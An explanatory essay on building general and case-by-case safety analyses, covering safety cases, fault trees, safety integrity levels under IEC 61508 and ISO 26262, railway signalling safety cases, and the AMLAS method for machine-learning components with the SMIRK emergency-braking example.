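# General and case-by-case safety analysis for AI systems

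## What a safety analysis is, and two ways to build a general one

A safety analysis is a systematic account of what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen, how serious it would be, and what prevents it. Engineers began writing such analyses around 1950 for space flight and some military equipment, and the practice has since spread to aircraft, cars, medical devices and systems that contain artificial intelligence. Most analyses cover one system doing one job in one kind of place. This approach takes a lot of work for AI, because the same model or robot can be used in many products and settings, and few developers or regulators want to start from scratch each time.

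The usual approach is to use a general framework, meaning a set of concepts, steps, requirements or arguments meant to serve many different systems. People can build one top-down, by writing the general framework first and refining it for each application, or bottom-up, by analysing particular systems first and generalising only from the results. Many efforts combine the two.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

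A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving while a person is within reach. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. This definition of risk comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide splits likelihood into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can hurt them, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Safety means that the remaining risk is tolerable, which depends on the context and on what a society currently accepts. The guide warns against reading "safe" as "free of risk", because every product carries some risk.

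A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a main claim, for example, that a lifting robot poses no unacceptable risk to the residents of a care home. The rest of the argument consists of smaller claims (the arm cannot press harder than a given force; the robot stops if a sensor fails) and the reasons why they together establish the main one. Evidence such as test results or inspection reports supports the smaller claims.

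In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a separate component of a safety case. They also insist that a safety case concerns outcomes, so a case that cites compliance with a standard must include an explanation of why compliance makes this system safe enough. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. An assessor is a person or body, independent of the developer, who judges whether the claims hold.

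Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners think well of them, and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case is no substitute for working through the possible paths from hazard to harm and estimating how likely each one is. A safety case can address every hazard it lists and still leave out an important one.

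### One robot in two buildings

The definition includes the words "in a stated setting" because the same system can need different protections in different settings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it has to come close to frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so its protections will include a limit on the force it can apply on contact and great care over the control software. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, so the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it, and to switch it on again from a safe distance.

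Under the ISO/IEC breakdown of risk, the same machine poses different risks in the two buildings. In the care home, exposure is close to constant, residents have little chance of getting out of the way, and a knock that would bruise a mechanic could break a resident's hip. The two buildings also need different protections. Switching off the robot's autonomy before people come near is sensible in a factory, but it would be useless in a care home because the robot's job there is to come near people.

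The two buildings differed in their context of use, which is the task, place, people and surrounding equipment with which a system operates. ISO's standard for factory robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats a robot as partly completed machinery. It does not use the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm with a soft casing and good force sensors becomes dangerous if a knife is attached to it.

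Even the safety standard that applies depends on context. ISO's draft standard for robots that must actively balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and refers readers elsewhere for homes and other non-industrial settings. These robots may become unstable without power, so cutting the power, the traditional way to stop a dangerous machine, could make a humanoid fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM accordingly puts mechanical stability and lifting first among the concerns for humanoids in warehouses.

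### Two meanings of "top-down" and "bottom-up"

Safety engineers already use "top-down" and "bottom-up" for something else, namely the direction of reasoning within the analysis of a single system.

Fault tree analysis is the standard top-down method. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as stepping backward from an undesired event to its causes. Take the event "the arm presses a resident harder than the permitted force". Suppose this happens only if the controller commands too much force (A) and, at the same time, either the force sensor reads low (B) or the protective stop fails (C). The tree then has the logical form

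A AND (B OR C).

The smallest combinations of failures that produce the event are A with B, and A with C, so no single failure on the list is enough. With invented probabilities of 1 in 1,000 per hour for A and 1 in 10,000 per hour for each of B and C, and assuming all three are independent, the probability of the event is about 0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.0001), or two in ten million per hour.

Such calculations tend to go wrong because they assume that failures are independent. For example, a single software error could make the controller push too hard and also corrupt the force reading, which would be enough to produce the event. If that error had a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour, it would be fifty times as likely as all the other causes in the tree combined. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues list the search for such failures among the main lessons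 for AI from older safety engineering.

Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes a component, such as the force sensor, lists the ways it can fail (it reads low, it reads high, it freezes), and traces the effect of each failure on the arm, the robot and the person. An extended version ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection, so that analysts can address the worst first. Both methods look for failures, but a robot can also hurt someone while working as its designers intended, for instance by completing a correct lift while the resident reaches for the bed rail. Car makers now analyse this kind of hazard separately, as the safety of the intended function.

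Even within this first meaning, the labels don't apply consistently. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the IEC's standard for failure modes and effects analysis starts from components, while a car-industry version of the same method starts from the whole system.

When "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe how a framework is built, they refer to whether the general part or the particular analyses come first. The two meanings are independent. For example, a team could draw a fault tree, reasoning top-down, for one robot in one care home, do the same for a dozen other robots, and then extract a general standard from the results. The team would have built the framework bottom-up, even though it reasoned top-down in each analysis. From here on, "top-down" and "bottom-up" refer to how frameworks are built.

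### What speaks for each route

The most obvious reason to write the general part first is that it can be reused. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a library of argument patterns, which are safety arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Filling in the blanks is called instantiation. The library is meant to save developers work and make risk assessments consistent across systems. An assessor who has read several cases built on the same pattern also knows where the next one is likely to be weak.

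A general framework can also cover systems that nobody has built yet, which standards for particular machines struggle to do. The proposal that led to the draft on balancing robots, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains that no existing standard fully covered walking robots in factories, though companies were already using them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded them, the standards for industrial robots did not deal with the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots did not deal with factories. ISO first responded with another standard for a particular kind of machine. It is now also working on *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), an early draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots. This draft generalises only after the gap appeared, and does so cautiously, leaving out robots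 that the existing industrial and service standards already cover.

The top-down route risks vagueness, because its text has to fit every system. The revision of ISO's standard for personal care robots has drawn this complaint. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the update addresses hazard identification, risk assessment and different scenarios of use, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this is a problem for robots that work closely with people. The final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, does cover physical contact between people and robots, so the objection is mainly about the lack of numbers.

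For the bottom-up route, the best argument is that particular systems are easier to analyse. This sounds backwards, since a general analysis leaves out detail, but McDermid and colleagues report it from experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car might have one motor for each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or rear motors only, either one on the axle or one per wheel. An analyst who does not know the layout has to work through all of them, because a motor that cuts out may slow one car and pull another to the side. The car industry's main functional safety standard allows such analysis "out of context", and the authors found it more complex than analysing an actual design. Somebody who starts from a real design has concrete hazards and a known setting, and can make claims that a test could refute. (Developers of general-purpose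 AI models mostly face the motor-maker's problem, since they assess a model before anyone has settled what it is for.)

The drawbacks of the bottom-up route are repeated work and lessons that may not carry over. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German social accident insurers (DGUV), sets out a careful method for checking whether a factory robot can hurt someone on contact. Its limits are based on research into pain thresholds, and it excludes household, service and medical robots. ISO's factory standard likewise assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. Someone has to do that research again for care homes, because the force a healthy fitter can tolerate is a poor guide to what the skin and bones of a frail 85-year-old can withstand.

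### Checkable requirements

A requirement or claim is checkable if an independent assessor could name evidence that would show it is not met. Compare two requirements for the robot:

- "The robot shall be safe and appropriately gentle when it touches people."
- "When the robot clamps a person's hand against a surface, neither the measured force nor the measured pressure shall exceed the limit in the table for hands."

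Nobody could show that a system fails the first requirement without arguing about what "gentle" means. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists "safe", "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient" and "robust" among its unverifiable terms. It tells writers to check whether anyone can show compliance by testing, demonstrating, inspecting or analysing the system, and whether they can do so at the level at which the requirement is stated. A requirement on a whole robot at work needs evidence about the whole robot at work, not just a data sheet for its motors.

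The second requirement follows the German insurers' method. The tester fixes a measuring device in place, with a spring whose stiffness imitates that of the body part (75 newtons per millimetre for a hand, 10 for an abdomen). The robot runs into the device or clamps it, while the device records the force at least a thousand times a second. The robot system fails the requirement if either force or pressure exceeds its limit. DGUV asks for both measurements because a sharp edge can produce a dangerous pressure with little force, while a padded arm can push hard enough to injure deeper tissue even though the pressure on the skin stays low.

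A checkable requirement can still be wrong. The limit in the table may be too high, or the tester may have left out the contact that eventually injures someone. It is also easy to write checkable requirements that are nearly empty. An assessor can verify "the manufacturer shall keep a written risk assessment" in a minute and learn almost nothing about the robot. A check is useful only if we would learn something about harm if it failed.

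### Four questions for every case

Frameworks differ in how they divide work between the people who write the general part and the people who apply it. Four questions reveal these differences, for railway signals and language models alike.

1. *What is fixed for all uses?* For factory robots, ISO fixes such things as emergency stops and protection against unexpected start-up, whatever job the robot will do.

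2. *What is left to the application?* ISO/IEC call this the critical issue for anyone drafting a standard. Either the committee assesses the risk of specific, known hazards itself, or it leaves each manufacturer to identify the hazards and assess them. With a factory robot, much of this falls to the integrator, the firm that combines the arm with tools, workpieces and a floor plan.

3. *Who checks the filled-in part, and against what?* The answer can be weaker than it looks. Under the European rules that DGUV described in 2017, the integrator had to give the customer the force and pressure limits for the expected contacts, but could keep the risk assessment that selected those contacts. A customer could therefore repeat the measurements without being able to see whether the integrator had chosen the right ones.

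4. *What happened in practice?* Accidents count here, and so do approvals, delays, and hazards that turned up only once the system was in use. So does the possibility that nobody used the framework at all.

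## Functional safety and railway signalling: a general standard completed for each use

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on some device responding correctly when it has to. For example, a float switch closes a valve before a tank overflows, and a light curtain stops a press when somebody reaches in. IEC 61508, the general standard for such devices, covers electrical and electronic equipment in every industry. IEC published the first edition between 1998 and 2000, so engineers have had more than 25 years to learn how much a single standard can settle for refineries, packaging machines and trains.

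According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the third edition, the general standard is mainly meant to help committees write standards for particular products and industries. Engineers can also use it directly where no such standard exists. It provides an order of work, a scale of reliability and a catalogue of techniques, but someone who knows the application has to decide how reliable a given device must be.

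### Sixteen phases and four levels

The work follows a life cycle of sixteen phases. In the first five, engineers settle the concept and scope, analyse hazards and risks, write the overall safety requirements, and allocate those requirements to particular devices or other protections. The next eight run from planning and detailed specification through construction and installation to validation, which checks that the finished protection meets the requirements. The last three cover operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. Hazard analysis comes early so that engineers study the tank or the press itself before anyone designs the device that will protect it. A team that started with a sensor it already sells might find only the hazards that sensor can detect.

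The scale has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level is a range of reliability for one safety function and is ten times as demanding as the level below it. IEC uses one measure for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | At most one demand a year: chance of failure when needed | More frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
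|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a site arrives at its level. A storage tank comes close to overflowing about once in ten years, which is a demand rate of 0.1 a year. The owner and the regulator can tolerate an overflow once in 20,000 years, or 0.00005 a year. If nothing but the float switch and its valve stands between a demand and an accident, then

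highest tolerable chance of failure = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005.

The function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

A second site has the same tank, switch and valve but takes many more deliveries, so its tank comes close to overflowing once a year. The limit is now 0.00005 ÷ 1 = 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. A switch that was good enough at the first site is ten times too unreliable for the second.

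Instead of buying a better switch, engineers at the second site could take the cheaper option of adding an independent overflow pipe that fails on one demand in a hundred. Only one demand in a hundred would then depend on the electronics, so the limit on their probability of failure would rise to 0.005, which is SIL 2. Engineers make this kind of trade in the allocation phase. Sometimes they have to add another layer of protection, because IEC does not allow anyone to claim a probability of failure below 0.00001 for a single system of this kind. If the tolerable accident rate at the second site were ten times lower, the required figure would be 0.000005, and the site would need another layer however good its switch was.

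All of this follows from the demand rate, the tolerable accident rate and the other protections, and IEC 61508 provides none of those numbers. The IEC draft does not specify a level for any safety function or mandate a method for choosing one, on the grounds that the choice requires detailed knowledge of the sector.

### How an assessor could find a level false

Parts of a SIL claim are easy to check. If the first site's records show three near-overflows last year, the demand rate of 0.1 and the SIL 3 claim based on it are almost certainly wrong.

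The reliability figure itself is harder to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails on no more than 0.0005 of demands requires about 6,000 consecutive demands without a failure. At one real demand every ten years, that would take 60,000 years. Engineers can stage artificial demands, but for the hardware they mostly calculate the figure from the components' failure rates and how the components combine, for example with a fault tree.

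Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate in this sense. Its failures are systematic: they come from mistakes in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, put a probability on such failures. It still lets a developer claim the target figure for a function after meeting all the standard's requirements, which draw on industrial experience and judgment. In practice, "SIL 3 software" is software written with the techniques that IEC prescribes for SIL 3.

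This is uncomfortably close to circular reasoning. An assessor can reject the claim after finding that a team skipped a review or left part of the program untested. But such findings are evidence about how the team worked, and relating them to the figure of 0.0005 depends on decades of experience with software written in the same way. The approach is defensible while new software resembles the old, and machine learning is the obvious case where it could fail.

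National committees finished voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). Among other changes, it adds requirements for how independent the people who verify, validate and assess a system must be. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected release date, so the 2010 edition stays in use until then.

### What a sector version adds

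As IEC hoped, committees have written versions of the general standard for their own industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. ISO 26262 is the best example of how much a sector can change the general standard.

A demand rate suits a tank better than it suits steering or brakes, which a driver uses all the time. ISO 26262 therefore uses its own automotive safety integrity levels, from A (lowest) to D. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the event could hurt someone (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for a typical driver to prevent the harm (C0 to C3). The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives level D. Each step down on any one factor generally lowers the result by one level, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. For example,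 an uncontrollable and possibly fatal failure that could do harm only in very rare driving conditions (S3, E1, C3) is rated A.

The third count has no counterpart in the tank example, which has no driver who could correct the fault. It draws on knowledge of the sector, and it lets engineers use the method without estimating how many times a year a steering fault creates a "demand". The method loses some precision because the class definitions leave room for judgment. Two carmakers can rate the same hazard differently, and the engineering society SAE has issued separate guidance to narrow the differences.

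### Three tiers of railway safety case

The railway industry went further than the car industry and divided the safety case itself into a general part and a particular part. The standard for signalling electronics is *EN 50129:2026* (2026), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It replaces the 2018 edition, and Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), put it into force on 2 June 2026. It covers equipment such as interlockings, which stop a signaller from setting routes on which two trains could collide. A supplier who complies with it and its companion standards does not also have to show compliance with IEC 61508.

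A railway safety case can have three tiers:

- A *generic product* case covers a device for use in many installations, such as an axle counter, which counts wheels into and out of a stretch of track to tell whether a train is still there.
- A *generic application* case covers a class of installations, such as interlockings for small stations under one country's signalling rules.
- A *specific application* case covers one installation at one place.

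The reason for the division is as much commercial as technical. European suppliers want to sell the same equipment to many national railways without arguing its safety from the beginning each time. CENELEC's term for this is cross-acceptance, which means that once one authority has accepted a product under the relevant standards, others can accept it without further assessment. In the November 2024 draft of the new edition, CENELEC limited this aim to generic products and generic applications. It does not cover specific applications because each is built for one place, such as a particular station.

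Application conditions link the tiers. An application condition is something that the user of a generally approved product must ensure for the product's safety case to hold. The maker of an axle counter cannot know which trains will run over it or how cold the cabinet will get, so the maker states the conditions required and shows that the counter is safe when they are met. The next table follows three invented conditions through the tiers.

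| Condition set by the maker of the counter | Interlocking for small stations | One particular station |
|---|---|---|
| After a reset, nobody treats the track as clear until a train has passed through | Fulfilled: the interlocking holds the signal at red until then | Engineers test that it does |
| All wheels are at least 30 cm across | Carried forward | Fulfilled: a local rule bans small-wheeled maintenance trolleys |
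| The cabinet stays between −25 and +55 °C | Carried forward | Carried forward to the operator, who inspects the heater every autumn |

O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* sets out what Ireland's rail regulator has looked for since February 2021. The applicant must show that every application condition from a related safety case is either fulfilled in the new case or carried forward as one of its conditions. An assessor can go down the list and find any condition that is neither. The final case concludes that the change to the railway is adequately safe, subject to the remaining conditions, which the people who operate and maintain the line must meet.

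### What the assessor checks at each tier

The assessor of a generic product checks whether it meets its specified requirements within its stated conditions. The evidence includes tests of correct operation, tests with simulated faults, and tests at and beyond the environmental limits. CENELEC defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. This definition has to be narrower at this tier than the one Buhl and colleagues use for AI, which concerns outcomes. *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, describes the companion standard EN 50126 as a way to develop a system without clear knowledge of how anyone will use it. Without that knowledge, an assessor can find that the counter misses wheels but cannot determine that a given line needs a better counter.

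For a generic application, the assessor also has to trace the product's conditions through the design and check whether the rules for adapting the design to a station permit only layouts that the safety case covers. An interlocking that is safe for stations with two platforms may have an untested flaw at stations with three. If the rules allow three, the assessor has found a fault in the generic safety case before anyone builds the station.

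At the specific application stage, someone checks the documentation against an actual location. O'Sullivan's checklist requires the project to identify exactly what it is changing, including positions on the network, version numbers and modification status. A project may refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work, but only the specific case can support permission to put the equipment into service. Where a safety case relies on the project's earlier safety plan, the checklist also requires it to refer to what the project has achieved, not what it intends to do.

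The handover between tiers preserves conditions well once they are written down, but it leaves out any that the maker never thought of. Risktec describes one way this could happen. European railway operators must assess changes under a common safety method that requires them to identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, whereas suppliers usually follow EN 50126, under which they should not list every trivial one. A supplier may therefore reasonably leave out a hazard that the operator has to manage. The assessors' jobs also differ. Under EN 50126, the independent assessor gives a professional opinion on whether the product is fit for its intended use. Under the common safety method, the assessment body checks that the operator followed the process and evaluates the results, which Risktec considers a lower bar.

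The scheme is also laborious. In *The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes*, Müller, Drewes and colleagues describe part of a European project that aimed to save time and money by removing redundant steps from railway safety cases. When they redrew an earlier edition of the standards as flow charts, they found that the texts left many things implicit, such as which tasks a team could carry out in parallel, and they had to work out much of this themselves. Even a mature, widely used framework can therefore depend on its regular users' unwritten knowledge.

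### Components built for an assumed car

Car suppliers face the axle-counter problem as well. ISO 26262 lets them develop a *safety element out of context*, a component that the supplier analyses before any carmaker has chosen it. The supplier bases the analysis on assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the component and what will surround it, and hands those assumptions over with the product.

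The flat electric motor that McDermid and colleagues found so hard to analyse without a known layout was a component of this kind. ISO's own ratings help to explain the difficulty. Suppose a motor suddenly stops driving. If it drives a whole axle, the car slows in a straight line, and an analyst might rate the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives level B. If it drives one wheel, the car may swerve. With C3 in place of C1, the level is D. (These ratings are illustrative.)

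A supplier who wants to serve both customers could build everything to level D, but would still have to analyse each use, because the right response to the fault also differs. With one motor per wheel, it may be safest to cut the motor on the opposite side at once so that the car stays straight, but a car with a single motor on the axle has no opposite motor to cut.

The reply to McDermid and colleagues is that the supplier need not cover every arrangement. It only has to state the one it assumes, which the carmaker then checks when integrating the component into a real vehicle. For example, anyone can check the assumption "one motor drives the whole axle" by looking under the car. If it is false, the carmaker has to redo the affected analysis, add a protection or buy a different component. As with the railway's application conditions, the supplier's guarantee holds only under the stated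 assumptions.

I think the reply succeeds, but it is a larger concession than it seems. A supplier who assumes one arrangement has in effect analysed one design, which is close to what McDermid and colleagues would have recommended. The analysis applies only to cars that share that arrangement. Integration checks also cover only the assumptions that somebody listed. For example, towing a car with its wheels turning can make some motors generate a dangerous voltage. If the supplier never considered this, the document will contain no assumption about towing for the carmaker to check against the vehicle.

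Under the draft of IEC 61508, an engineer can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this does not give that part a final SIL. The machinery version, which IEC (2026) last updated in March, gives a subsystem a "maximum SIL" instead. A "SIL 3 sensor" in a catalogue can therefore be used in a SIL 3 function, but it provides no protection if it is installed on the wrong side of a tank.

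### Which parts survive machine learning

Everything so far assumes that somebody wrote down what the device should do and then built it. Machine learning does not fit this assumption, because developers train a model on examples, which largely determine what it does. ISO and IEC examined the consequences in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024), which contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

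The report sorts AI in two ways, one of which is by technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods to make up for the shortfall. Class III covers AI for which no known methods would reduce risk sufficiently. A single component can span several classes. For example, the ordinary program libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to fall in Class II or III.

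The other way is by use:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1, B2 | A tool during development only, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
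| D | Kept apart from the safety function, with no effect on it |

Level C deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. The report's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. In the tank example, suppose the first site starts using an AI scheduler for its deliveries, which keeps the tank closer to full and raises the demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year. The site would then need SIL 4 instead of SIL 3, even though the float switch hasn't changed.

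An annex assesses the software techniques in IEC 61508 and marks most of them as applicable to AI, including black-box testing, simulation, failure analysis and version control. The exceptions are few but important, because they include most of the techniques for looking inside a program. Coding rules work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal proof is possible for some portions of the code but hardly ever for all of it.

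The problem is clearest in test coverage. In ordinary software, a tester can check that the tests have exercised every branch of the program, since an unexercised branch could contain an undetected mistake. A neural network typically has no such branches. It runs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with one photograph of an empty road could exercise nearly all of the code and provide almost no evidence of whether the network recognises a child.

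The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes further difficulties, and each removes something that the older argument relied on:

- *There is no specification in advance.* The choice of training data takes its place, so an assessor has no individual statements to trace through the design to the tests. (The annex nevertheless marks traceability as applicable, which seems optimistic for the model itself.)
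- *Protections are not separable.* In ordinary software, engineers usually design each protection so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and test it alone. Extra training images of pedestrians at night may improve the model at night and make it worse at something else.
- *Behaviour is hard to predict*, even where the underlying algorithm is deterministic.
- *The world drifts away from the training data.* A model can become less safe although nobody has changed it, and updating software in a safety function is a major undertaking.

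As a partial replacement, the report ties the data to the hazard analysis through four questions. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario that the analysis found? Do the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario? Is the test set large and diverse enough? Do the results stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant? An assessor can use these questions to find gaps, such as a test set with only four wheelchair users at dusk when the hazard analysis mentions that scenario. But the report doesn't set a general threshold for how much data is enough, and good answers to all four questions still don't show what the model learned from the data.

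Engineers can also avoid the difficulty by putting a conventional protection between the AI and the hazard, such as a simple speed limiter that the AI cannot override, and making the safety claim for the limiter. The AI then moves from level A to level C, and much of the older method applies again. This doesn't work where the safety function itself has to recognise something complicated, as when a car must brake for a pedestrian.

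### Where the new standards stand

A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing general standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The first part contains the requirements, which DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes as supplementing the existing functional safety standards, not replacing them. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

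The new edition of IEC 61508 relies on this unfinished work. Under the 2025 draft, the standard applies on its own to Class I algorithms, but to Class II only together with TS 22440. For Class III, it provides safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs the algorithm but no way to assess the algorithm itself. The draft is open about this limit, but the most capable models are likely to fall in Class III.

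Carmakers already have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, a form that ISO uses to publish guidance before a full standard is ready. It covers safety requirements, data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. Developers can also organise this evidence with argument patterns written for machine learning. The specification focuses on established kinds of machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publication.

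## Machine-learning components: one sequence of steps filled in for each model

The functional safety standards help engineers decide which older techniques still work on a trained model, but offer little help in arguing that a particular model is safe enough. Researchers at the University of York have written a general method for making that argument, known as AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. The developers of a pedestrian detector and a cancer-screening tool would go through the same stages and fill in the same patterns, but with different requirements, data and test results. The method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the model goes into use, such as training a network on labelled photographs.

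### Requirements from the surrounding system

AMLAS starts partway through a safety analysis, after someone has derived safety requirements for the whole system from the hazards. These requirements are its first input, and the developer also needs descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role in the system. AMLAS has no step for checking that the system-level requirements are right. Its first argument pattern includes the explicit assumption that they are, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify.

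The requirements for a model can depend on where it is used. For a cancer-screening model, they depend on how closely an independent clinician checks the output. Models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with the demand for beds. If a conventional sensor can also detect pedestrians, the requirements for the learned detector may be less strict.

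The order of work in AMLAS avoids the difficulty that McDermid and colleagues had with the electric motor, because nobody argues for the model's safety until the system around it is known. A developer therefore cannot use AMLAS to assess the safety of a model that has no surrounding system yet.

### The six stages

| Stage | What the developer produces | What the completed argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
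| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the machine-learning component | The component meets them in its stated surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a review of them | They preserve the intent of the system's requirements, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checks | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
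| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The model passes the internal tests, and its type, settings and development process suit the task |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or mathematical proofs, and a log of the strategy | The model meets each requirement on inputs its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and tests of the complete system | The system stays safe with the model inside it, even when the model makes a mistake |

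In the second stage, the developer turns a requirement about the world into one about the model. The York guidance gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. An image model outputs boxes on a picture, not positions on the road, so the developer might require that no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole pedestrian. A performance requirement might be an accuracy of at least 93%, and a robustness requirement might be that the model identifies people whatever their pose.

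The third stage produces separate data for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide this data from the model's developers. Developers who knew about a difficult image could adjust the model to handle that image without making it any better at similar ones.

A data set usually can't cover every combination of conditions. For example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to find the combinations with no data and explain why those gaps are acceptable. A large data set can also be badly unbalanced. They cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

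If a test fails, the team may have to return to the data or even the requirements. After deployment, the system has to keep monitoring the assumptions behind the safety case. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight could measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk. The daylight limit is much like a railway application condition, except that the car itself checks it.

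### From a missed pedestrian to a target of 93%

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from beginning to end and published all 34 of the documents and other items it calls for. They believe they were the first people other than its inventors to apply it in full, although the York team gave them a workshop. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The simulated conditions are close to ideal: a rural lane in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a car travelling no faster than 70 km/h.

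SMIRK's radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a "safety cage", built mainly around a second network, checks whether the object resembles the training data and rejects it if it doesn't. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks, and then it brakes at full power.

The team identified two hazards at a workshop: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to intervene in ghost braking.

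The first hazard leads to a number as follows:

1. *Hazard:* SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake.
2. *System requirement:* SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. *Requirement for the detector:* it shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away.
4. *Numerical target:* 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres.
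5. *Test data:* 158,066 simulated images within that distance. They contain a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the development data.
6. *Result:* 94.4% with the safety cage, and 96.1% without it.

Between steps 3 and 4, "all valid scenarios" becomes 93%. That figure comes from the York guidance, which gives it only as an example of a requirement. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in tests of the whole system. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents, the way engineers do when they choose a safety integrity level for a float switch.

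The system tests included 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, which the team chose from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 metres per second to about 3. Both count as passes, because the test was whether SMIRK braked. The team also ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes instead of people, and SMIRK did not brake for any of them.

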